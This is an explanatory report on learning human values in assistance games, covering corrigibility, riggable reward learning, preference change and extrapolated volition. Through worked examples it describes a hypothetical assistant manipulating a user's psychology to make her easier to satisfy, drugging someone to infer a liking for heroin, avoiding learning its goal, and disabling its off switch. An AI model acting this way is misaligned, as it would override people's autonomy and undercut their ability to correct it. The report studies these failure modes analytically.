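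Such a rule also has to cover a machine that never asks or that disables its off switch beforehand. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) addresses these cases with a small set of utilities and proves that they are sufficient for the machine to accept correction in an adapted version of the partially observable off-switch game. It defines a working switch as one that would leave the machine off if the machine waited for the human and she ordered it to turn off.

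When outcomes are uncertain, lexical priority requires the machine to choose the option with the lower risk of disobedience, even if the difference is one in a billion, and no matter how much more good the other option would do. A machine that followed this rule literally might do nothing but guard against disobedience. Builders could have it ignore very small risks, but they would have to choose a threshold, and below it the machine would again be making a finite trade-off between obedience and other goods.

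The rule also means that if Ann refuses every evening to practice, the machine will never schedule practice, however sure it is about θ*. Her extrapolated values can guide its suggestions and the many choices she doesn't care enough to veto, but they can't overrule her. The post *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* treats willingness to accept correction as a matter of degree and argues that even a machine that falls somewhat short might avoid the worst catastrophes. A machine that obeys every refusal but is otherwise free to pursue θ* still has something to gain if Ann stops refusing, and it may be able to get her to stop.

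## Keeping the assistant from shaping the values it learns

Suppose the assistant obeys every refusal. By its own estimate of θ*, it would gain 0.2 for each evening it got Ann to agree to practice instead, or 20 over a hundred evenings. To persuade her, it might play recordings of the music she used to love or make her ashamed of using her phone. Either tactic would change her psychology z and, since θ* = E(z), might also change the values that extrapolation returns.

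### When to take the snapshot

Whether θ* changes depends on the base time. The assistant can alter E(z at t), but not E(z at t₀), because t₀ comes before its first move.

But a fixed base time can also exclude real growth. Suppose Ann has a child at 35 and comes to care about things that E could never have reached from her psychology at 30. A moving base time would include these new values, but it would also include her shame about her phone.

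It also gives the assistant a reason to change Ann. Suppose that helping her with her music is worth 1 an evening by her current extrapolated values. The assistant could instead turn her into someone who would be content with her phone even after long reflection, and satisfying her would then be worth 2 an evening. If making the change means a one-time loss of 30, the extra 1 an evening makes up for it after 30 evenings.

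A fixed base time removes this incentive, but not every incentive to influence Ann. The machine with an incentive to get her to stop refusing has a fixed goal, and her refusals prevent it from achieving that goal.

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the options with an envelope. If we tell an agent to maximize the reward written in the envelope an hour ago, it can't affect its goal. If the instruction refers to whatever the envelope will contain in an hour, the agent can write its own reward. The instruction could instead refer to what the envelope would have contained in an hour if we had never turned the agent on. The agent can still write a message, but it learns nothing from that message about what would otherwise have been there.

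For Ann, the last instruction means extrapolating from the psychology she would have had at time t without the assistant. This allows for growth that would have happened anyway, but excludes anything she learns from the assistant, even if she is glad to have learned it. The imaginary Ann may also become less like the real one over time. After twenty years she might have a different husband and different children, and the assistant would be serving the real Ann according to values extrapolated from the imaginary one.

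### Learning a goal or choosing one

Armstrong and colleagues define two properties that a good learning process should have. They represent the process as a rule that gives a probability to each reward function R once the agent has a complete history h of its actions and observations. The process is *uninfluenceable* if the reward function depends only on the environment and the history serves only as evidence about that environment. Formally, there must be probabilities P(R | μ) for each possible environment μ such that

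P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) P(μ | h)

for every complete history, with the sum over all environments. The process is *unriggable* if the average reward function that the agent expects to end up with is the same whatever policy it follows.

In one example, a child asks one parent which career to pursue and adopts the answer as its goal. Becoming a banker is worth 10 under the banker reward function, while becoming a doctor is worth only 1 under the doctor reward function.

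| What the child believes | Influenceable? | Riggable? |
|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, and either answer is equally likely | No | No |
| Each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other | Yes | No |
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | Yes | Yes |

In the second case, the child has an even chance of either answer whichever parent it asks, but if the parents disagree, its choice of parent determines its goal. In the third case, the child knowingly picks a career by picking a parent. It would ask the mother even if doing so scored one point less than asking the father under either reward function, because 10 − 1 = 9 is still more than 1.

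Armstrong and colleagues prove that every uninfluenceable process is unriggable and that, with a large enough set of possible environments, every unriggable process has an uninfluenceable counterpart that leads to the same best behavior. But an agent may still manipulate its own goal when the process is unriggable. Suppose a coin flip decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and its goal is for its own side to win. Before the flip, it can change that goal to having the other side win. Either way, there is an even chance that its goal will be for white to win, so the process is unriggable. The agent switches anyway, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

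In a simulation on a small grid, an agent with a riggable learning process avoided learning its goal. It could walk to some money, worth 10 to a banker, or to a stethoscope, worth 1 to a doctor, and each step reduced its reward by 0.1. It could predict that both parents would say "doctor", but until it asked, its goal remained an even mixture of the banker's and the doctor's. So it never asked, and took the money for an apparent reward of ½ × 10 − 0.1 = 4.9. Under the doctor's goal, it earned −0.1. A machine that counted only the conclusions Ann had actually reached would have a similar incentive to keep her from thinking about music.

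Extrapolation from a fixed base time meets both conditions, because we can treat Ann's psychology at t₀ as part of the environment μ, so that μ determines θ*. The same is true if we extrapolate from the psychology she would have had without the assistant. If the base time moves, θ* generally depends on what the assistant has done, so the process can be riggable.

However, fixing the base time requires builders to decide a great deal in advance. Armstrong and colleagues warn that a learning process is almost certainly riggable if people can modify it while it runs. To avoid rigging, builders may even have to define beforehand what counts as "asking" and who counts as a "parent". In Ann's case, they would have to get E right before the machine starts.

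### Armstrong and Shah on rigging

In *How should AIs update a prior over human preferences?*, Armstrong warned that a CIRL machine might drug someone with heroin, since she would then ask for more and the machine would infer that she likes it. Shah replied that this danger applies to a machine with two parts. One part, the estimator, infers rewards from behavior using the Boltzmann formula. The other, the actor, has a better model of the world and tries to get a high score from the estimator, so it would learn to trick the estimator.

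Shah argued that the best policy for a CIRL game doesn't work like this. The game has a true reward from the start, and a single system both learns about it and acts. The system's beliefs must therefore satisfy conservation of expected evidence, meaning its current belief equals the average of the beliefs it might hold later, weighted by the probability it assigns to each.

Ann's first evening is an example. The machine starts with a 0.775 probability that she would favor practice on reflection. It expects her to scroll with probability 0.6, which would lower its estimate to about 0.69, and to practice with probability 0.4, which would raise it to about 0.91. The average is

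0.6 × 0.6875 + 0.4 × 0.90625 = 0.775.

If the machine hides her phone so that she is certain to practice, it learns nothing from seeing her practice, so its estimate stays at 0.775. It therefore can't plan to make itself believe that she loves music.

Shah accepted that such a machine could still do terrible things. If it had the wrong model of people, it might give someone heroin as a test, conclude that she loves it and keep giving it to her. But it would be making a mistake about her preferences, not deliberately corrupting its own evidence.

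Armstrong answered in *Reward functions and updating assumptions can hide a multitude of sins* (2020) that a compound reward can produce the same behavior without any rigging. Suppose the machine knows that a person would refuse heroin if asked now, but would want it if she were drugged first and asked afterwards. CIRL assumes that she knows her reward function, so the machine needs a reward function that explains both answers. In simplified notation, one candidate is

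R = I₁R₁ + I₂R₂.

I₁ is 1 if the machine asks her before she has had any heroin, and I₂ is 1 if it drugs her first; each is otherwise 0. R₁ rewards keeping her off heroin, and R₂ rewards supplying it. If the machine can earn 1 by asking first and 5 by drugging her first, it drugs her. Its belief about R never changes, so it obeys conservation of expected evidence, and no part of the machine has misled another.

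Armstrong thinks Bayesian reasoning makes this worse. A cruder machine might have a rule against drawing conclusions from anything it forced on a person, but a Bayesian machine that assumes people know their rewards has to account for the second answer as soon as it can predict it, even if it never gives her the drug.

Builders can't ban all compound rewards, because some are reasonable. For example, people want food when they are hungry but not when they are full, and a patient may want an operation only if she consents to it. The reward for the operation is then its benefit multiplied by an indicator of her consent. A machine that maximizes this product has an incentive to obtain her consent by whatever means the definition of consent allows.

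Armstrong's more formal *Biased reward-learning in CIRL* considers a robot whose first move can manipulate the human into pursuing a different reward. Armstrong rejects the interpretation that the robot is only learning a compound reward she knew all along, because she doesn't know any such reward and in practice the robot still chooses which part of it to pursue. The robot's choice also depends on how the rewards are scaled, which is arbitrary. Suppose the robot gets 5 if it manipulates her and 1 if it doesn't. Dividing the first reward by ten wouldn't change how she behaves after being manipulated, but the robot would get only 0.5 from manipulating her, so it would leave her alone. Her behavior can't show which scale is right, so the scale has to come from the prior.

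A commenter suggested that CIRL may be unable to represent manipulation, because both players see the whole state of the world and the human's internal state isn't in it. The model would need an extra state that the robot can affect but not see. Present psychology z could be that state, but the builders would still have to choose the base time.

By the end of the exchange, Shah and Armstrong disagreed less than they had seemed to. Shah agreed that a complicated enough reward function can justify any behavior, and that updating on the assumption that people are rational would probably be unsafe. He had claimed only that the best policy for an assistance game won't rig the learning process relative to that game's own prior. Armstrong admitted he had misunderstood this, and agreed that rigging is impossible if the prior and the updates concern things the machine can't influence. But he warned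 that a process can appear to meet this condition and still be riggable. For example, a machine might start out undecided between giving people cake and giving them death, and update on whatever the programmer says, even though it can influence what the programmer says.

Shah's argument is a good reason to fix the base time for extrapolated values. It provides much less protection if E itself returns a compound reward. If θ* rewards Ann's practicing on evenings when she agrees to, θ* is fixed, but the machine still has a reason to influence whether she agrees.

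### Choosing what to show

Shah's argument also covers only what the machine expects according to its own model. An example from an online forum shows how badly the machine can do when that model is wrong. A person has circular preferences. When offered two options at a time, she takes A over B, B over C, and C over A. A machine decides which options to show her. It assigns equal probability to two reward functions, one giving A, B and C the values 0, 10 and 5, and the other 0, 5 and 10. Showing all three options reduces the reward by 1.

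The machine assumes that she will pick the best option she sees:

| Options shown | Value under 0, 10, 5 | Value under 0, 5, 10 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| B and C | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| A and B | 10 | 5 | 7.5 |
| A and C | 5 | 10 | 7.5 |
| A, B and C | 9 | 9 | 9 |

So the machine shows her B and C, and she takes B. If the machine updates by the Boltzmann formula with β at 1, it becomes 99.3% sure of the first reward function. If it had shown her A and B, she would have taken A, and it would have become 99.3% sure of the second, because both reward functions rate A below B but the second does so by a smaller margin. When she sees all three, she picks C half the time, B a third of the time and A the rest. Showing her all three would reveal more, but the machine avoids it to save 1.

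The machine did nothing wrong by its own model, in which B and C were equally likely choices, so its expected belief stayed at 50%. But anyone who knew about her circular preferences could have predicted that she would take B. In the example, this information can be available even to the machine, because its inferences still follow CIRL's assumption about how she chooses.

The remedy is to predict her choices from her psychology z. A machine that did this would learn nothing about θ* from her choosing B over C, because it would already have predicted that choice. It would then need E to decide how, or whether, to resolve the circularity.

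### Heroin and strawberries

Armstrong compares heroin with strawberries. Someone feels sick at the thought of eating strawberries, but an AI knows that after a few tries they would become his favorite food. If the AI talked him into trying them and he came to love them, most of us would see nothing wrong, but we would object if it did the same with heroin. We also wouldn't want the AI to prevent every change in people's tastes, because then nobody could learn to like anything new. A rule that permits arguing but forbids forcing may not help much either, since Armstrong suspects that a sufficiently powerful AI would find little difference between the two.

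E has to distinguish the strawberries from the heroin whichever base time is used. With a moving base time, the man's later psychology contains either a love of strawberries or a craving for heroin, and E has to keep the first and discard the second. With a fixed base time, he starts with an aversion to both, and E has to discard the aversion to strawberries and keep the aversion to heroin. Giving him more facts won't separate the cases, because it may be true of both that he would want more after trying them.

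The difference therefore has to be in E already, as part of what Armstrong calls a bridging law. E could use the man's higher-order preferences, as Armstrong's synthesis and Ku's MetaEthical.AI do. He probably wouldn't mind enjoying another fruit, but would hate to become an addict. These preferences should come from before the change, since heroin might alter his opinion of addiction too. But good teaching also changes the standards people judge it by, and a student who comes to love difficult music may think his earlier standards were poor. If E always uses the earlier standards, it will reject some of the growth that a moving base time was supposed to allow.

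Shah conceded that assistance games "don't even come close to addressing" challenges of this sort.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, make a similar point with two mathematically identical examples. In one, an AI can expose Bob to conspiracy theories, which he doesn't want to see but would want to see once he believed them. In the other, an AI trainer can nudge Diana to exercise, which she doesn't want when she is tired but favors once she has more energy. In both examples, the original self assigns a reward of −100 to each act of influence and 10 to being left alone, while the changed self assigns 100 to influence and −100 to being left alone.

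If each day counts by the values the person has that day, three days of influence score −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 and three days of inaction score 30, so the AI should influence both people. If only the original values count, it should leave both alone. Many people would want it to influence Diana and leave Bob alone, but no rule based only on these numbers can produce that result. Carroll and colleagues accept that a fuller description might distinguish the two cases. E does receive one, since z includes what Bob and Diana think about the kind of people they want to be, but the builders still have to specify in E which of those details matter.

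### Which self should judge?

Carroll and colleagues built these examples to study what an AI should optimize when it can change people's preferences. In their model, a person's cognitive state determines her reward function, and the AI's actions can move her from one state to another. They compare eight criteria for good behavior, and several of them correspond to a choice of base time:

| Criterion | Whose values judge each step | Extrapolated version | Weakness |
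|---|---|---|---|
| Initial reward | The person at the start | E(z at t₀) | Can lock in early values |
| Real-time reward | The person at that moment | E(z at t) | Rewards making her easier to satisfy |
| Final reward | The person at the end | E(z at the last step) | Ignores objections from her earlier selves |
| Natural shifts reward | The person as she would have been without the AI | E applied to that person's z | Gives up on improvements the AI could bring about |
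| Privileged reward | One set of values chosen as correct | θ* itself | Somebody has to choose it |

The extrapolated versions are this report's additions. Carroll and colleagues classify coherent extrapolated volition as a privileged reward, but note that no real person could ever reach the cognitive state it refers to. The classification fits θ* in general, because the machine judges everything by one idealized set of values. But θ* is also extrapolated from a real person at a particular time, so it has some of the same problems as the criterion based on that person's values at that time.

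Lock-in is less severe for E(z at t₀) than for the plain initial reward. If Bob already believes in conspiracies when the AI arrives, an AI optimizing his initial reward has an incentive to keep him believing in them, and even to restore those beliefs if he recovers. A good E would correct his false beliefs before determining the reward. However, it would not necessarily correct a value he holds for bad reasons, and any mistake E makes about him is permanent.

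A machine with a fixed goal can still change people. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. An AI that serves this ambition encourages him to become one. He then hates the life, which scores −10 per step under his new values, but the AI keeps encouraging him because only his old values count. The same could happen to Ann if her extrapolated values favored a career in music and years of practice made her miserable. A good θ* might give weight to her later misery, but fixing the base time doesn't guarantee that it will.

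Making the machine plan only for the short term has mixed effects. It rules out manipulation that takes a long time to pay off, such as spending 30 evenings' worth of effort to make Ann content with her phone. But a recommender that plans only one step ahead may serve clickbait, while one that plans further ahead would account for users losing trust in it.

Two papers from 2026 show that the choice is still open. *Constructive Alignment* uses reflective endorsement as its measure, and a machine that simply maximized it would have the same incentive to change people as one that maximized the final reward. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* avoids the problem by fixing all preferences in advance.

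Carroll and colleagues conclude that each of the eight criteria either permits undesirable influence or is too cautious to be useful. They use very simple examples and assume that the AI already knows how people's reward functions change, so their results show that each criterion can fail but not how often it would.

The most cautious of the paper's own criteria allows a plan only if every self the person could become would consider it at least as good as doing nothing. Among the allowed plans, it selects one for which any other plan that is better for some selves is worse for others. In both Bob's and Diana's cases, only doing nothing meets the criterion.

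Builders could add θ* to the standards used to judge the assistant's actions without letting it override the others. Forcing Ann to practice would then be ruled out because the present Ann objects, and encouraging her to scroll would be ruled out if θ* favors music. The assistant might still be allowed to keep her instrument in tune.

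## Testing whether there is a single set of values to learn

When the machine gives a 60% probability that Ann would, on reflection, favor practice, it treats her extrapolated values θ* as a fact it hasn't yet discovered. Bayes' rule divides probability among candidates on the assumption that exactly one of them is true. Whether extrapolation provides a single true candidate depends on why the machine is unsure.

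It may lack information about Ann. Perhaps a cruel teacher drove her to give up lessons, and anyone who knew this could predict what she would want after reflection. An assistance game suits this kind of doubt, because more evidence about her will reduce it.

The machine could also have a complete record of Ann's psychology z and an exact definition of the extrapolation procedure E, and still be unable to finish the calculation. In that case an answer exists, but the machine won't find it by watching her.

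Or E may allow several acceptable ways of reflecting that lead her to different values. In that case there is no single set of values to find, however much the machine learns or calculates.

### An answer that costs too much to compute

Adler (2016), in *Aggregating Moral Preferences*, uses Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, to separate what is possible from what we merely can't rule out. Nobody has proved or disproved the conjecture, so it is reasonable to believe either answer. But mathematical truths hold in every possible world, so one of the answers was never possible. The same is true of E(z) if z is on record and E is a definite calculation. Only one ending to Ann's reflection is possible, even though it may seem that she could end up favoring either practice or her phone.

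Standard Bayesian reasoning can't represent this kind of doubt. An ideal Bayesian agent gives probability 1 to everything that follows logically from what it knows, so if it knew z and E, it would already be certain of E(z). A real machine needs some way of estimating the results of calculations it hasn't finished. It could run a version of E that takes less computation, such as a simulated month of reflection, and treat the result as evidence. Suppose it assumes that a simulated month gives the same result as the full calculation 80% of the time, whichever result is correct. If the simulation comes out in favor of practice, the machine's estimate rises from 60% to 86%. The arithmetic is the same as for evidence from behavior, but this evidence comes from a computation that doesn't involve Ann. The 80% is also a guess, because nobody has run the full calculation.

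Some definitions of E might never return an answer. If E simulates a person until her values stop changing, for example, it might run forever. Turing proved that no program can determine whether every program will halt, and Rice's theorem extends this to every nontrivial question about what programs compute. In *Against utilitarianism*, Gwern considers using Rice's theorem against a moral theory that resembles extrapolated volition. If people and lives are programs, no procedure can correctly judge how good every life is. But Gwern thinks this argument proves too much, because it would also defeat almost any other moral system. A utilitarian, for example, might find a bomb that will destroy the planet if a certain program halts. Gwern's solution is to allow the procedure to make mistakes.

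In the discussion of Gwern's post, a commenter pointed out that a day spent reading a good book is obviously better than a day of being beaten up by angry baboons. Someone replied that a program consisting only of the instruction "halt" will just as obviously halt, but that this doesn't solve the halting problem. Both are right. The theorem rules out a method that works for every possible mind, but a machine could extrapolate Ann's values correctly without one.

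For a simulated person, computing time is the bigger obstacle. A simulation with a fixed amount of memory has finitely many states. If each state determines the next, the simulation must eventually stop or start repeating itself, and a program could in principle detect which. But with n bits of memory this could take 2ⁿ steps, and 2³⁰⁰ is far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Builders could stop the simulation after a thousand years so that E always returns something, but the answer might then depend on the year they chose.

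### Two orders of argument

Suppose Ann could spend her evenings practicing alone, seeing friends or playing in an amateur band. E presents every relevant argument to a simulated Ann, but it has to present them in some order. If she hears the arguments about achievement first, she comes to regard friends as a distraction, and the later arguments about friendship don't move her. If she hears about friendship first, she comes to regard solitary practice as vanity. Her final utilities are:

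| Order of arguments | Practice alone | See friends | Play in a band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Achievement first | 10 | 0 | 6 |
| Friendship first | 0 | 10 | 6 |
| Average | 5 | 5 | 6 |

This isn't what Yudkowsky calls spread or muddle, because each result is predictable and consistent with itself.

If the machine treats the two rows as equally likely candidates for one true θ*, it chooses the band, which is worth 6. It also concludes that learning which row is true would let it choose something worth 10, a gain of 4, so it should be willing to give up almost 4 to find out.

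If both orders are acceptable, there is nothing to find out. A machine that studies Ann more closely will still choose the band, and the studying will reduce the benefit from 6 to 3.

The machine could do worse by running E once to settle the question. With the arguments about achievement first, it would schedule solitary practice and believe it had achieved 10, but with friendship first it would be equally confident about sending her to see friends. Each choice is worth 0 under the other order and 5 on average, which is less than the band. If the machine can choose the order, it also has an incentive to pick the one that makes its goal easier to achieve. Fixing the base time doesn't prevent this, because both results come from the same z.

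The machine can allow for the possibility that there is no answer. Let d be the probability that there is one. An investigation that finds the answer if it exists, and otherwise reports that it doesn't, is worth 4d. An investigation that always returns an answer, even if the order of the arguments produced it, is worth

10d + 5(1 − d) − 6 = 5d − 1,

so it does more harm than good if d is below 20%. (This scores the case with no answer by the average, which depends on the scales of the two functions.)

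Researchers could estimate d by running E, or an approximation that takes less computation, with the arguments in many different orders. If there were two possible results and half of all orders led to each, twenty random orders would all give the same result only about once in 500,000 tries. If only 5% of orders led to a different result, twenty random orders would all give the usual one 36% of the time, so the test can miss rare exceptions. Researchers could try something similar with real people by randomizing the order of arguments in a long deliberation. Even if every order led to the same result, that result could still depend on other choices in E, such as how long people reflect.

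Builders could avoid the problem by specifying an order. If E presents the arguments alphabetically, θ* exists and the machine can learn it. The machine would still calculate that learning it is worth 4. But an exact definition doesn't make the answer important, and nobody who cared about Ann would give up anything to know what she would think after hearing the arguments in alphabetical order.

### Judging lives she hasn't led

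Philosophers have examined idealized preferences mostly in theories of well-being. A full-information account holds that a person's good is roughly whatever she would choose for herself if she fully understood her circumstances and the lives open to her (outlined in a review by Norlin, 1995). Rosati (1995), in *Full Information Accounts of the Good*, calls this better-informed self the "Ideal Advisor".

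Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argues that the approach is unworkable. To compare a life of music with a life of scrolling, the idealized Ann has to know what each is like. Gwern's summary of Sobel's argument considers how she could find out:

- She could learn about a life without living it. But some experiences may teach her things that she couldn't learn in any other way.
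- She could live the lives one after another and remember them all. But a woman who remembers many other lives wouldn't experience this one as Ann would.
- She could forget each life before starting the next. She would then judge each from the inside, but her judgments might conflict, and something else would have to reconcile them.

Murphy (1999) quotes Sobel's related worry that the limitations that idealization removes "play a fundamental role in shaping our capacity to value". For example, Ann may treasure a free evening because she has few of them, while someone with a thousand years to think might not treasure one.

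*Well-Being and Changing Preferences* rejects the idea of a single judge. It argues that how good a life is for you depends on how you feel about it while you are leading it, and that how you would have felt about a life you never led has no bearing on how good that life is for you. If so, even a perfectly informed judge outside both lives could not settle which is better for Ann.

Gwern replies that Sobel's argument assumes the idealized judge must never make a mistake. Without that assumption, she could learn about lives from descriptions, or forget them between trials, and still compare them well enough. This suits a machine that has to estimate θ* anyway. But a rough comparison needs a correct one to approximate, and Sobel's argument casts doubt on whether there is one. Another commenter on the post answers more directly that two lives are incomparable if some of a person's informed selves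 recommend one and some recommend the other. This preserves idealization, but it gives up the single θ* that the machine was supposed to learn.

According to Beaulieu (1997), Rosati objects that the judgments of our fully informed selves lack authority for us, because the account identifies a person with her current motivations, which may conflict with her ideals about what kind of person to be. Beaulieu replies that a person's ideals are themselves part of her motivations. The combined proposal can use this reply, because z includes Ann's views about her own desires. The reply helps less if reflection also changes those ideals, so that the Ideal Advisor no longer shares Ann's original ones.

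The philosopher Peter Railton's version of the account, as Adler quotes it, may help here. We ask the idealized self what he would want his actual self to want if he were in the actual self's circumstances. An idealized Ann might be bored by every piece an amateur band can play, but still want the actual Ann to join one. E could therefore return either the idealized Ann's own values or her advice to the actual Ann. Advice seems the better target, since the actual Ann has to live with the result.

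Following an idealized advisor is safe only if the advisor cares about the person she advises. Gwern reports Sobel's suggestion that an idealized self might despise us as pathetic and wish us dead. Gwern dismisses this as anthropomorphism, but a simulated person who has reflected for a thousand years is still at least partly a person.

### Correcting a watch

Enoch (2005), in *Why idealize?*, asks why someone who thinks our desires make things good for us would want to correct those desires. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, quotes Enoch's analogy with a watch. We change a watch's battery because the correct time doesn't depend on what the watch shows. If the watch made it noon by showing noon, any reading would be right, and a dying battery would give us no reason to distrust it. Likewise, if Ann's desires determine what is good for her, correcting them looks arbitrary. If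 we correct them to make them a more reliable guide to what is good for her, then something other than her desires makes it good.

In an assistance game, the answer affects what θ stands for. If there is an independent fact about what is good for Ann, E(z) is a measurement of it, and the machine should allow for E being wrong. If there is no such fact, E(z) is correct by definition, but the builders need some other reason for choosing this E. *A defence of informed preference satisfaction theories of welfare* similarly distinguishes between treating preference satisfaction as what welfare consists of and treating it as evidence of welfare.

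Enoch considers the answer that idealized desires give the right results, but objects that many other theories could be made to do so. He also considers whether ordinary practice justifies idealizing, since people who are unsure whether something is good for them try to imagine it more fully. Enoch thinks they do this because they implicitly believe in values that don't depend on their desires. He concedes that his argument doesn't defeat someone who openly proposes to revise the ordinary idea of value. Sobel points out that many well-known defenders of idealization had proposed such a revision.

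Sobel, who had argued against full-information accounts in 1994, offers a further reason for idealizing, which is that it gives people a more accurate understanding of their options. To find out which flavor of ice cream someone likes best, we might clean her palate between flavors, make sure she is equally hungry each time, and vary the order so that leftover toothpaste doesn't always spoil the same flavor. We can do all this without knowing which flavor will win, and her own liking still decides the result. Sobel also doubts that philosophers chose idealized desires to get answers they already believed, because anyone who wanted to do that would be unlikely to pick a procedure whose results are so hard to predict. Enoch wasn't persuaded and replied in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*.

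Sobel's reply is a good defense of the factual part of E. Telling Fred which box contains the diamond gives him a more accurate picture of his options. The condition that he become more the person he wishes to be is harder to defend, because this changes Fred himself.

The taste test also differs from Ann's case because the taster has a favorite flavor once the toothpaste has worn off. Order is therefore a source of error, and varying it works. Ann has to hear the arguments in some order, and she may have no preference left if we remove the effects of both orders.

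### The agent inside the shell

Economists have faced a similar problem since experiments showed that people's choices don't always follow the standard theory of rational choice. They often treat the departures as mistakes and reconstruct the preferences people would have acted on if they had reasoned correctly. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) call this "preference purification". In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, they argue that this approach treats a person as a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell, and that this view is problematic both psychologically and philosophically.

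Suppose Ann practices when her instrument is out on its stand and scrolls on her phone when it is in its case. Someone trying to purify her preferences would regard one of these choices as a mistake, but no rule of good reasoning determines where the instrument should be when she decides. If we remove the influence of the instrument's location, we may find no underlying preference between practicing and scrolling.

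The objection is strongest against the idea that θ* is already inside Ann and merely hidden by her mistakes, which a defender of E doesn't have to believe. E could check whether her attitudes fit together by standards she accepts, and change those that don't, without assuming that some part of her is a perfect reasoner. Armstrong took a similar position when he said he was constructing a utility function, not discovering one.

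But people can often make their attitudes consistent in more than one way. Ann could leave her instrument out every evening, or stop feeling that she ought to practice. If her standards allow both, E has two possible results, and the two-row table applies to her again.

### Idealized people who disagree

A machine that serves many people has to combine their extrapolated values. Adler studies a closely related problem in metaethics, the study of what makes moral claims true. On an ideal-advisor account, moral facts depend on what a community of advisors would prefer if they were rational, well informed and impartial. If these advisors disagree, the account needs a rule for combining their preferences.

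Michael Smith argues that fully rational people share the same desires by definition, because a person can justify a desire only by reasons that others could also recognize. Adler answers that this argument works only if the justification can't refer to the person who has the desire. Suppose one fully rational person prefers Renaissance painting because it fits values he has held since childhood, and another prefers modern painting for the same kind of reason. They can understand each other completely and still disagree. The same could happen with moral views. Sarah might impartially prefer much higher income taxes because equality fits the deepest values that she and her parents have always held. Adler thinks it is reasonable either to accept or to reject the claim that rational people must agree.

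If they can disagree, a few plausible conditions leave very little choice of rule:

- If everyone strictly prefers x to y, x is better. If everyone likes x at least as much as y, x is at least as good.
- Everyone counts equally.
- Whether x is better than y depends only on how people rank those two.
- The combined ranking can leave some pairs unranked, but it can't go in a circle.

Adler proves that if there are more than two options and people could have any combination of rankings, only the Unanimity Rule meets these conditions. Under this rule, x is at least as good as y only if everyone likes x at least as much as y. Majority voting fails because it can produce circular rankings. If three people rank the options ABC, BCA and CAB, majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A.

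Suppose two neighbors share a hall and must decide how to use it in the evenings. Their extrapolated utilities for three possible uses are (10, 0, 6) and (0, 10, 6). The Unanimity Rule ranks none of these uses above another, because the neighbors disagree about every pair. The rule can reject a fourth use worth 5 to both, since both prefer the one worth 6. With more people, even such rejections become rare. If one person in a million would dissent on reflection, there would be about 8,000 dissenters in a world of eight billion, and one is enough to leave two options unranked.

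Idealized people may sometimes agree more than this. Adler finds it hard to believe that any of them would prefer the torture of 100,000 babies to the torture of none. If the possible disagreements are limited, majority voting can satisfy the conditions. But if the same pattern of rankings must also produce the same result in every situation, and wide disagreement is possible in enough situations, the Unanimity Rule is again the only option, even in situations with less disagreement.

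Builders could drop some of these conditions and add up the strengths of people's preferences, but they would then need a common scale and would have to decide which preferences to count. Adler treats combining people's interests and combining their moral views as separate problems, while a person's extrapolated values include both interests and moral views.

In the notation used here, the shared parameter is

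θ* = F(E(z₁), …, E(zₙ)),

where F is the rule for combining people's values. Their behavior is evidence about each z, but it doesn't reveal which F the machine should use. Two machines could have identical and correct beliefs about everyone's extrapolated values and still act differently because their builders chose different rules. This problem comes on top of the earlier result that behavior alone can't identify even one person's values.

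The builders could try to choose the rule that people would want on reflection, but people might disagree about that too. Suppose 60% would choose majority voting and 40% would choose the Unanimity Rule. A majority vote between the two would select majority voting, while the Unanimity Rule would rank neither above the other.

### Preferences with gaps

Benavoli and colleagues propose that the machine allow for some options being incomparable, instead of looking for a single utility function. They criticize RLHF because it usually makes people pick one of two answers, with no way to say that they can't compare them.

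The machine would need to distinguish incomparable options from equally good ones. Suppose Ann divides her evenings equally between practice and friends. If she values them equally and follows the Boltzmann formula with β = 2, she should choose practice 88% of the time once its value rises by 1. If a better instrument should make practice clearly more valuable to her but she still chooses it half the time, equal value explains her choices poorly. This tests only her present preferences. To test θ*, the machine would have to offer similar improvements to the simulated Ann after she had reflected.

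Incomplete preferences can be represented by a set of utility functions, where one option is better than another only if every function ranks it higher. For Ann, the set contains both rows of the table, so the machine stops trying to find out which row is true, but it still has to act. If it rejects only options that are worse than some other option in both rows, it keeps practice, friends and the band. If it keeps only options that are best in at least one row, it rejects the band, because practice is best in the first row and friends in the second. Builders therefore have to choose between these rules, and their choice determines whether the machine can pick the band, the option that looks safest.

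*The Specification Trap* argues that representing several values in this way only postpones the problem, because when the machine acts it must still use a hidden weighting, pick arbitrarily or ask a person, and asking becomes impractical if there are too many decisions. If the values are truly incommensurable, there is no correct weighting for the machine to discover.

Asking Ann about her evenings seems practical. In the off-switch game, the robot waits for the human because her decision is evidence about the reward. Ann's answer would instead settle a question that θ* leaves open. But θ* doesn't include a rule that the machine must let her settle it, so the builders would have to add one.

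A machine with incomplete preferences can also make things worse through a series of permitted steps. Suppose Ann belongs to an unusually good band, worth 7 in both rows. The machine may replace it with solitary practice, because neither is better than the other. Later, it may replace practice with the ordinary band for the same reason. Ann is now in a band worth 6 when she could have stayed in one worth 7. To avoid this, the machine has to remember the options it has given up and refuse any new option that is worse than one of them in both rows.

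### Targets other than a complete θ*

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose aligning AI systems with normative standards negotiated by the people they affect, instead of with preferences. A music teacher can do her job well without knowing what her students would value after a thousand years, and an assistant might do the same if people agreed on what a good assistant does. People who disagree about the best life may still agree on such standards.

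Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, also reject preferences as the target, but worry that people with bad values would write them into the standards they negotiate. They instead propose a fixed minimum, under which an AI system should aim at competence within the limits of factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness, and adapt to different people's values only where these limits allow. They describe this minimum as what people want when they reflect on the kind of AI they would like to deal with. It therefore extrapolates only people's views about AI, not the rest of their values.

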